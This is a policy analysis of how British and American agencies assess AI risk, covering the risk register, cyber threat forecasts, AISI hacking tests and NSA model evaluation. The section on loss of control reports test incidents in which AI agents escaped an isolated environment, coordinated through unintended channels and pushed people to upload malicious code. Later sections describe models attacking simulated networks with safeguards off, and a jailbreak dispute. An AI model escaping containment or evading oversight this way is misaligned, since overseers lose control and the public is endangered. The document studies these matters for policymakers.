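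There is a good argument for describing five possible futures instead of giving a precise probability. If nobody knows how fast AI will improve, a precise probability could make ministers overconfident. With the five futures, a department can test a policy against each one. If a plan to repair hospital computers faster works well in all of them, the department can go ahead without knowing which is coming.

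The argument fails when the best policy depends on which future occurs, and departments have to give each risk in the register a number in any case. Suppose a department thinks the chance of a particular cyber attack in the next two years is 2% if AI progress slows, 4% if it continues at its current pace and 12% if it accelerates sharply. To score the risk, the department has to decide how probable each scenario is.

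| Weight given to slower, continued and very fast progress | Chance of the attack | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5%, 47.5%, 5% | 3.5% | 3 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 4.8% | 3 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 6.6% | 4 |

The middle row comes from giving each of the five scenarios an equal chance. The office wants the scenarios to be a "shared baseline" that makes planning across government more consistent. The scenarios can give departments the same stories but not the same probabilities, so two departments could weight them differently, without saying so, and reach different scores.

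Two other mismatches make the handoff harder. The scenarios run to 2030, while the July 2026 register's ratings of malicious risks cover only the two years to mid-2028. The scenarios also leave out any new action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them, while the register's ratings have to reflect how vulnerable real targets are. A department that borrowed the level of danger from "Take-Off" without adjusting it would be rating the threat for the wrong date and possibly against the wrong defences.

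The first set of scenarios also shows how lag can build up. The office developed it in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025. In March 2024, leading AI models could complete software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, with a success rate of about 50%. By February 2026, according to figures the office cites from the testing organisation METR, the task length had reached 12 hours, 180 times as long.

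### AI as a chronic risk

The register mostly covers *acute* risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. *Chronic* risks do their damage over years, and the government puts AI in this group, along with climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. It removed chronic risks from the secret assessment in 2022 and began designing a different method for them. The result, the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 risks in seven themes.

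AI is partly a chronic risk. It may slowly change the job market, or weaken public trust as convincing fakes spread. But AI can also make a sudden attack more likely. To connect chronic and acute risks, the government requires every department that owns an acute risk to give evidence of how chronic risks affect it. For example, the department that owns the risk of a cyber attack on the water supply should consider whether AI makes such an attack easier.

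This rule has an advantage over a single entry for AI. If the register contained both "cyber attack on water infrastructure" and "attack using AI", a planner could count the same attack twice. Keeping AI inside the other entries avoids this, and the UK government's guide to the register gives cyber attacks as its example: AI can automate them, make them faster and let less skilled people carry them out. (Whether official assessments of the cyber threat have kept up with AI is a separate matter.)

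But the rule also spreads one uncertainty across many entries, which the register then presents as if they were unrelated. Suppose 20 attacks are possible, each with a 2% chance of happening within two years. If they are independent, the chance that three or more happen is 0.7%.

Now suppose that all of them depend on AI. There is a 10% chance of very fast progress, which would raise the chance of each attack to 11%, and otherwise each has a 1% chance. The average is still

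0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

so every attack keeps the same score of 3. But the chance of three or more is now 3.9%, over five times higher. Nothing on the chart would tell a planner this, because the scores in the two cases are identical.

Emergency services that can cope with one attack may be unable to cope with three. In November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) called British plans "largely out of date" because they deal with a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, and not with several that happen together or set one another off. The register's linked scenarios could help, but departments would also have to share their assumptions about AI so that someone could see how many entries would get worse at once.

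### Where does loss of control belong?

The hardest case is loss of control, in which AI systems act on their own and evade human oversight. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include it. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. He replied that AI was "referenced in the 2025 National Risk Register as a chronic risk" and that the science department's separate AI Risk Register "includes AI-loss-of control scenarios."

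The July edition does not appear to have changed this. The guide still describes AI as a chronic risk, and neither the guide nor the Cabinet Office's press release for the new edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), mentions loss of control among the additions. The new entries include interference in democracy and cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water and the police. The press release links the cyber attacks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI, so AI influenced the register although it has no acute entry of its own.

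Keeping loss of control in a specialist list lets the people who understand AI best update it without waiting for the next national assessment. But a planner in a hospital or a water company reads the national register and may never see the specialist list. Scenarios on that list are also hard to compare with a flood or a power cut, because they don't appear on the national chart. In July, five months after the minister's answer, the government broke up the science department, which owned the list.

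By then there was more evidence that an AI incident could be acute. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement of 7 September, described several cases over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. One agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through unintended channels. Some agents tried to get people to take real-world actions, such as uploading malicious code.

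These incidents are weaker evidence of a national emergency than they may sound. All of them happened in testing or development, in some cases after researchers had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and Narayan said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. But the organisations involved had all met their countries' security standards. The incidents can't be used to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, but they make it harder to assume that loss of control can only develop slowly.

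The government is preparing for it as an emergency in any case. It has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build the ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October the Cabinet Office warned that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It was also considering whether a cyber security bill should cover loss of control.

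If officials added loss of control to the register, they would have trouble fitting it into either method for scoring likelihood. The method for malicious threats starts with an attacker's intent, but there may be no human attacker. The method for accidents relies on data and modelling, and usually assumes that the hazard doesn't respond to defences, whereas an AI agent might look for a way around a security barrier. The scoring period is also unclear, because two years would suit a technology that changes this quickly, but the present rules set five years for an event that nobody intended.

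One defence of leaving AI out is that the register needn't list every cause. The Cabinet Office chooses scenarios that represent the common consequences of many events. If an AI agent shut down the water supply, people would need bottled water just as they would after an attack by criminals, and the register already has an entry for that. This defence is strong for relief work but weaker for stopping the incident, because engineers facing an agent that copies itself between systems need different skills and tools from engineers repairing a broken pump.

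### The Dutch alternative

The Dutch government commissions a network of institutes to assess national risks together, rather than asking each ministry to rate its own. The network, called the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts, includes the public health institute RIVM, the applied research organisation TNO, the international relations institute Clingendael and the general intelligence service AIVD. It writes scenarios, rates how likely they are, and scores the harm to a fixed set of national interests, such as the country's territory, its economy and the safety of its people.

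The Dutch arrangement addresses two weaknesses in the British one. A British department that owns a risk is often also responsible for reducing it, so it can use a high score to support a request for money or a low one to suggest that its policies work. Analysts in a Dutch institute have less to gain either way, although many depend on government funding. The Dutch arrangement also brings people who study technology and people who study adversaries into the same assessment. When they rate a cyber attack, an engineer can explain the conditions of a test directly to an intelligence analyst.

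Institutes that assess threats together can still have the same blind spots. The network's 2016 National Risk Profile also used influenza as its main pandemic scenario, so working together did not lead the institutes to expect a coronavirus. Joint work can also hide dissent from readers. The Dutch approach works better against lost caveats and biased scoring than against assumptions that everyone holds.

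Size also matters, since a country with many large departments and several intelligence agencies may find it harder to include all the relevant people in one network. But the British expert panels already bring outsiders together to challenge each scenario. The government could move partway towards the Dutch system by asking the same panels to write the first draft, with an AI model tester and a threat analyst on each panel where AI is relevant.

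### Does a register need to forecast?

British officials' general reply to many of these criticisms is that the register is a planning tool and "is not intended to be a prediction of future events", in the words of the July press release. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) says the same about the worst cases in its own assessment of health threats.

This is correct about the scenarios. A hospital can see that it needs a generator without knowing what will cause a power cut, and it can use a scenario with a specific length and severity to work out how much fuel to store. The register isn't wrong just because a flood lasts four days instead of the scenario's two weeks. Planning for the worst plausible case is also reasonable when running short would be much worse than having supplies left over, as long as officials don't add further caution at every step.

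But the reply doesn't cover the likelihood scores. According to its introductory page, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) includes an updated assessment of how likely the risks are, and the guide uses both likelihood and impact to identify the most significant ones. A statement that something has a 5–25% chance of happening within five years is a forecast, even if it also serves another purpose. Such forecasts can also be checked as a group. If 20 risks each have that likelihood, which is a score of 4, between one and five of the scenarios should occur on average over five years. If none occurred over several editions, or ten occurred in one, the scores would probably be wrong, although a common cause such as a war could trigger many at once.

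Some preparations depend more on forecasts than others. Bottled water and generators are useful after many kinds of disaster, so a rough likelihood for each cause is enough. Flu drugs have a narrower use, and the pandemic showed the cost of buying them for the wrong disease. A team that can respond to runaway AI agents is more like the flu drugs. The Cabinet Office says it will require new expertise, and people with those skills are in demand elsewhere. Ministers need at least a rough idea of how likely an incident is and how soon it might come to decide how large the team should be.

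Governments also need to decide how much risk to accept, which they cannot learn from a forecast. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, found that the UK has not defined acceptable harms from AI or thresholds for risk. Without a threshold, a department could learn that the chance of losing control of an AI system had risen from 1% to 4% and still not know whether it had to act.

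## How far did the UK's cyber threat assessment fall behind its AI tests?

On 7 May 2025, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely to 2027". A year later, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI model had become the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. The NCSC did not publish a new assessment until November 2026.

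The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, looked two years ahead and concluded that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. The NCSC replaced it with the May 2025 assessment after about 15 months. Tech Monitor quoted Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the new version, as saying that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", so the analysis was probably somewhat older than its publication date.

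### What the NCSC expected

In 2025 the NCSC thought AI would mainly help attackers do familiar things faster, such as researching victims, writing deceptive messages and sorting stolen data. It expected the most significant change to come from AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws, but thought skilled attackers would still "need to remain in the loop" during advanced attacks.

"Unlikely" means a chance of about 25% to 35%, so a single fully automated attack in 2026 would not have proved the NCSC wrong. The deadline is also unclear, because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

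The NCSC wrote that the "development" of such attacks was unlikely, which is ambiguous in another way that matters more for the comparison with AISI's tests. It could mean that the technology would not be good enough, which is a capability forecast, or that no attacker would use it, which is a threat assessment. Laboratory tests are strong evidence about what the technology can do, but much weaker evidence about whether attackers will use it.

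The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely". The summary at the front of the document lists six key judgements, five of which contain the words "almost certainly", but it includes neither this warning nor the judgement about automated attacks.

The warning changes how a reader should use the word "unlikely". Suppose the NCSC's analysts saw a 65% chance of a technical surprise and a 30% chance of fully automated attacks, and thought such attacks had only a 10% chance if no surprise came. The chance of attacks after a surprise must then have been about 41%, because

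(0.65 × 41%) + (0.35 × 10%) ≈ 30%

On these figures, analysts who saw the surprise happen should have moved from "unlikely" to "realistic possibility" without changing any of their earlier views.

### How AISI measures progress

AISI summarises a model's hacking ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method.

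1. Testers set tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Some involve attacking a website, and others involve reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code.
2. They assign each task the time a human expert would need. They timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
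3. They run the model on each task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
4. From the success rates, they estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.
5. They fit an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. The curve gives a doubling time.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was 16 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds four times in five on tasks like AISI's that take an expert 16 minutes.

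In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. METR's results for general software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. METR's result supports AISI's estimate because the two organisations use different tasks, but they test many of the same models, so both estimates would be misleading if those models were unusual.

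### How wrong could the estimate be?

The token limit makes the models look weaker than they are. AISI keeps it because, without it, the best models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. In the simulated network attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, forty times that limit, and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more.

The token limit shortens the time horizons, and it probably also makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. If the limit held back every model equally, the doubling time would be unchanged.

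The human times could be too long or too short. If every time were 30% too long, every time horizon would also be 30% too long, but the doubling time would still be 4.7 months. The doubling time would change if the percentage error grew with task length. For example, if tasks that experts rate as ten times longer really took only eight times as long, each measured doubling would be slightly less than a true doubling, and the true doubling time would be about 5.2 months.

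| Source of error | Effect on time horizon | Effect on doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit and basic software for running the models | Too short | Probably too long |
| Estimated human times | Either way | None, if all are wrong in the same proportion |
| Only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few timed experts | Either way for the best models | Either way |
| Few models in the trend | Little | Between 4.1 and 5.0 months if AISI leaves out any one model |
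| No task longer than 12 hours | Unknown for the best models | Unknown since spring 2026 |

None of these errors is likely to reverse the finding that the time horizon was growing fast. They matter more for predicting when models will reach a particular level, and AISI says its evidence can't show that.

### Two models that beat the trend

In May 2026, AISI reported on two models that did far better than either trend predicted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once testers removed the token limit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit.

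If the best models typically had a time horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, the faster doubling time would put it at about 52 minutes by May 2026. The two models were reliably completing tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. Six tasks are a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

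AISI also ran both models on its *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "The Last Ones" as a 32-step attack on a corporate network and "Cooling Tower" as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

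A newer version of Mythos Preview achieved this. The version in AISI's earlier report had not completed "Cooling Tower". Because both versions had the same name, a threat analyst who had read the earlier report and saw no new model on the market would have had no reason to reassess the model's abilities.

### How long was the lag?

A time horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(t ÷ d) in *t* months. The table applies both of AISI's doubling times to the period after the NCSC's assessment.

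| Months since May 2025 | What happened | Growth if doubling every 8 months | Growth if doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Ministers warned businesses that AI was changing the threat | 2.6-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 12 | AISI reported the two models that beat the trend | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 18 | The NCSC published a new assessment | 4.8-fold | 14-fold |
| 24 | (May 2027) | 8-fold | 34-fold |

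For the judgement about automated attacks, the important date is when the time horizon reaches the length of a whole attack, so a 34-fold increase in task length doesn't make an attack 34 times as likely. If the time horizon is now *H* and doubles every *d* months, and an attack would take an expert *T*, that date is *d* × log₂(*T* ÷ *H*) months away.

If an advanced attack takes an expert 40 hours, models would need 7.2 doublings from their September 2025 level of 16 minutes to reach it. That would take 58 months at the slower rate, until mid-2030, or 34 months at the faster one, until mid-2028. An analyst who knew both of AISI's doubling times could therefore still have called fully automated attacks "unlikely to 2027".

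Results from two models in spring 2026 brought both estimates forward. Starting from 12 hours in May 2026, models need only 1.7 more doublings, which moves the slower estimate three years earlier, to July 2027, and the faster one 18 months earlier, to January 2027. The 12 hours is a guess, because AISI's tasks were too short to show where the best models begin to fail, and a real attack involves more than a long test.

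A sudden jump was therefore a bigger problem for the NCSC than steady growth. If it had reviewed its assessment in February 2026 using AISI's latest doubling time, it could reasonably have kept a judgement that was out of date by May.

The assessment was 18 months old when the NCSC replaced it, but the lag was only six or seven months, because the change in capability that mattered came in spring 2026. The lag may have been shorter still inside government. AISI made its February estimate internally and didn't publish it until May, and it says it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, so NCSC analysts may have heard about the estimate months before the public did.

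### Do the two records conflict?

The simulated attacks of spring 2026 were easier than the attacks the NCSC had in mind.

| | AISI's simulated attacks | The attacks the NCSC judged unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | The model started with access to the network | The attacker has to break in |
| Defenders | None | Staff and software may notice and respond |
| Network | Small | Any size |
| Model | One of the most capable available to AISI | Whatever the attacker can get |

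The lack of defenders makes the success rates hard to interpret. A model that succeeds 30% of the time and can try again freely has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. On a defended network, a failed attempt may give the attacker away. If half of all failures alert the defenders, who then shut the attacker out, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46

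or 46%, however many attempts the attacker planned. If every failure alerts them, the chance is 30%. The same test result can therefore mean anything from a near-certain break-in to a likely failure, depending on a quantity that AISI did not test.

Defenders can also use AI. The NCSC argued in its annual review that they keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems under attack and can monitor and change them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes a government project, DROMOS, that used advanced models to search official networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, which attackers can't exploit once officials fix them.

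The spring results therefore weakened the NCSC's reason for its judgement about end-to-end attacks, but did not contradict the judgement itself. The NCSC had reasoned that skilled people would need to stay involved, and the tests showed that this was not necessary, at least in AISI's simulated networks.

A harder test followed in the autumn, on a range called Zero Energy that AISI and the NCSC designed to imitate the network of a research company with many good security practices. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the designers planted no flaw for the models to find, unlike in earlier ranges. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solved the range in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. AISI had spent five months building the range, and models solved it the first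 time testers used it.

Zero Energy removed one of the main objections to the spring results, that the networks were easy targets. It partly removed another, because the models started without login details, but a configuration mistake gave them more internal access than AISI had intended. The objection about defenders still applies because nobody was watching the network, and AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection or cause harm on a live network. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.

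The two bodies published their accounts of Zero Energy on the same day, 1 December 2026. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that the progress of AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, but said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC therefore passed on AISI's main caveat intact, probably because it had helped to design the test. Its estimate of likelihood was less clear, because "possible" isn't one of the terms on the yardstick.

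The NCSC also told companies that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely to be out of date. Its own May 2025 assessment falls within that period.

### What officials said in the meantime

Government warnings changed well before the formal assessment did. On 15 April 2026, two ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models were becoming able to do work that had once needed "rare expertise". At the time, Liz Kendall ran the science department, which contained AISI. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, published a notice, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, which directed companies to an NCSC article on why defenders should prepare for frontier AI (the most advanced models). In May, AISI's report on the time horizons also referred readers to the NCSC's advice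 on using AI to find flaws.

In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years. That month, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the lecture included a new NCSC judgement that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

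The new judgement uses a weaker probability term than the NCSC's 2025 warning because it makes a stronger claim. In 2025, the NCSC said AI would "almost certainly" improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws by 2027. The new judgement is about what attackers will do, across many systems at once, rather than what they will be able to do.

On 25 June the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to the NCSC about frontier models (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The NCSC replied on 16 July, but its reply did not become public until 2 September (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). At AISI's faster rate, the time horizon would grow by about a quarter in those seven weeks.

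The replacement assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November and covers the period to 2028. In its annual review the same month, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, locking the victim's files until the victim pays. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, adds that the NCSC considered China the state best placed to use AI against such targets, and highly likely to intend to do so. This is a more complete threat assessment than the 2025 judgement about automated attacks, because the NCSC names an adversary and assesses capability and intent separately.

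### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers connected AI agents to software that security teams use to test their own organisations. They ran the agents on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on commercial models, using access bought from illegal resellers. Of these programs, Artex was getting the most attention.

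The agents tried one weakness after another in systems connected to the internet. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold from which people or agents could continue. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools didn't let attackers do anything they normally couldn't.

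Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the annual review on 3 November, officials had pointed to a surge in the number of flaws that software companies were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The review covers the year to 31 August, so its figures, including 80 nationally significant incidents, leave out the autumn attacks and can't be used to judge whether AI was increasing attacks by then.

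Both statements could also be true at once. Suppose criminals make 100 attacks a month, and the number that use AI goes from 5 to 30 while the total stays the same. AI-assisted attacks would have risen sixfold without any rise in exploitation. Some of the apparent rise could come from investigators learning to recognise the software, much as extra satellite pictures made tanker lorries in Iraq seem more common.

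### Which judgements held?

By December 2026, most of what the NCSC had predicted in May 2025 had happened or was happening.

| Judgement in May 2025 | Likelihood | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks will become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Probably held, given the autumn rise |
| AI will improve existing methods rather than create new ones | Highly likely | Held |
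| More groups will get AI tools for breaking into systems | Highly likely | Held |
| Attackers will exploit newly disclosed flaws even sooner | Almost certain | Probably held |
| There will be a technical surprise | Likely | Held |
| Only highly capable states will get the full benefit of AI in the near term | None given | Doubtful |
| Attackers will develop fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | Undecided |

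The second judgement is the best supported. HSToday's *Cyberattacks increase over 50% in past year, UK security agency says* reports that the NCSC's 2025 review found states using AI to enhance existing tactics, and the 2026 review found that most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and deception. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways. The judgement was also a riskier prediction than it looks, because many people expected AI to produce new kinds of attack.

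The evidence on newly disclosed flaws is less direct. In 2025 attackers already needed only days to exploit a flaw after its disclosure. The NCSC now tells organisations to repair internet-facing systems within hours, which suggests it thinks attackers have become faster, but the advice doesn't show how quickly they now exploit flaws.

Some of the assessment's correct predictions deserve little credit. Attackers were already using AI when the NCSC wrote it, and models were improving, so a prediction of more attacks and wider access could hardly fail. The assessment gave no rate for either, so it was consistent with both a 10% rise in attacks and a tenfold rise.

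The autumn attacks don't settle whether the NCSC was right about fully automated attacks. Its judgement was about advanced attacks, and these, though heavily automated, used known flaws against poorly maintained systems. The judgement will probably prove correct if "to 2027" means the start of the year, but if it means the end, a 25% to 35% chance now looks too low, since models can already get through a well-secured network when nobody is monitoring it.

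The judgement about states is now the most outdated, and it is the only one in the table that the NCSC stated without a probability. The NCSC assumed that advanced operations would need investment, training data and expertise that other groups lacked. A median cost of $168 per successful attack makes investment a much smaller obstacle, although criminals still have to get past the safeguards that AISI turned off. The NCSC expects open models, whose users can often remove the safeguards themselves, to reach a comparable level during 2027. AISI's reporting suggests that open models trail the best models by four to six months. If so, criminals could get an equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and May.

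## How do US AI evaluators and intelligence agencies divide the work?

In the United States, as in Britain, a civilian body was the first to test AI models for the government, while intelligence agencies judged who might misuse them. In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, a leading role in both jobs, but only where they concern cyberattacks.

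### From a standards agency to an intelligence agency

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and does not regulate AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed to provide NIST with their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

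Most of the evidence about adversaries was secret and belonged to other agencies, so in November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute formed a task force with the Departments of Defense (including the NSA), Energy and Homeland Security, among others. Each agency kept its own responsibilities, but testers could now ask intelligence analysts which AI capabilities mattered.

Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the AI Safety Institute stayed open. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons.

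By mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI had agreed to let the centre evaluate their models. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of American and Chinese AI institutions, no other part of the US government knows as much about testing advanced models. But the centre can only make recommendations, and its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Defense Department.

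### What the order does

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to set up the following process.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
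2. The NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

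The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may not get the model until much later. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

The civilian testers have a small role. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the process. The NSA's director must also consult CISA, two White House officials and, where appropriate, the Defense Department about the threshold, but isn't required to consult NIST.

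The order is somewhat unclear about what the director decides. After describing the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting one threshold for all models or designating each model separately. With a fixed threshold, anyone who had a model's score could tell whether it qualified. If the director judges each model separately, the decision could also depend on other factors, such as how easily a hostile state could steal the model.

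Either way, the decision combines a test score with a judgement of danger, because the score alone doesn't show who would misuse the model. The NSA now helps produce the score, its director decides which scores matter, and its analysts already follow the foreign groups that might use the model.

The order does not extend this arrangement to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. For nuclear weapons, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, was already doing something similar. Since April 2024 it has worked with national laboratories to test Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment. Its experts know which facts would help someone build a bomb, but they could not fully explain this to a tester without a security clearance.

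According to the Congressional Research Service, the new process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating.

Civilian testing continues alongside the classified tests. In July NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Two parts of the government may therefore give the same model different scores, and only officials who can see the classified score will know that they differ.

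### What the NSA gains by testing models itself

The main gain is that threat intelligence can shape the test. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a foreign group completes four of them 90% of the time but the fifth, staying hidden, only 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the group's chance of completing the attack is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.033

or about 3%. An AI model that raises the fifth step to 50%, and changes nothing else, increases the chance tenfold, to 33%. But the average success rate over the five steps rises only from 73% to 82%. A tester who doesn't know where the group usually fails might report a modest improvement. An agency that has watched the group fail would know to test the model on staying hidden.

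Secret tests can also be more reliable, because developers cannot train a model on questions they haven't seen. In the earlier example of a hacking exam, a pass raised the probability that a model had the ability from 10% to 31%. If secrecy cuts the rate of false passes from 20% to 10%, a pass raises that probability to 47% instead. However, the order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", and this advantage shrinks as they reveal more about the questions.

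A single agency also has fewer handoffs where a caveat can get lost. An engineer who knows that a model succeeded only on an undefended network can tell the analyst directly, and secrecy between organisations doesn't prevent the analyst from asking. The analyst may still disregard the caveat, as the CIA's weapons analysts did when they believed Curveball despite knowing about warnings that he was unreliable.

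### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders cannot check the classified tests for mistakes. AISI published its time-horizon estimates along with their weaknesses, such as the token limit. If the NSA's tests have a similar flaw, only people with clearances can find it, and many of them will work for the agencies that designed the tests.

The secrecy covers more than the test questions. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records about the voluntary framework, and the government released 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents in November. Keeping the questions and the threshold secret makes sense, because they could show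 adversaries what American cyber forces can do and what they fear. That reason doesn't seem to justify withholding the general rules for dealing with companies.

NIST's first agreements did not provide for publication, so the loss is smaller than if the earlier civilian tests had been fully open. But classification mostly prevents evaluators from publishing their methods, which a civilian centre doing unclassified work can choose to do.

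Combining the jobs can also hide disagreement. A merged office, for example, might have hidden the Department of Energy's dissent over Iraq's aluminium tubes. If NIST's testers thought the NSA's threshold was too high, they would have no formal part in the decision and probably couldn't object publicly.

The NSA also has its own interests, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and its director also commands the military's cyber forces. A model that finds unknown software flaws would be useful to the NSA, even though it would be dangerous in an adversary's hands, so the agency might judge the model partly by how useful it would be to keep. The order limits this problem by putting the Treasury in charge of a separate clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, although the Treasury must consult the NSA in setting it up.

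### The June withdrawal

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and seven weeks before the process was due, the government used a compulsory power against Anthropic. The company's Mythos 5 model was very good at hacking, and Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards. In the spring, Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release and given defenders controlled access through Project Glasswing.

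On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, according to *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026). The Commerce Department acted under export control regulations. According to the Asia Society, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 because foreign adversaries might "jailbreak" it (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). Anthropic disputed this reason, saying that the jailbreak was narrow and did not work for every kind of request. The two sides then reached an agreement. Hersman dates the models' return to 30 June, while other accounts date it to 1 July.

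The dispute was partly about a capability finding. Suppose testers try two jailbreaks on the same 200 dangerous requests, and one gets answers to 4 of them while the other gets answers to 180. In both cases the testers can truthfully report that they jailbroke the model, but an official who reads only that sentence can't tell whether the safeguards failed on 2% of the requests or 90%.

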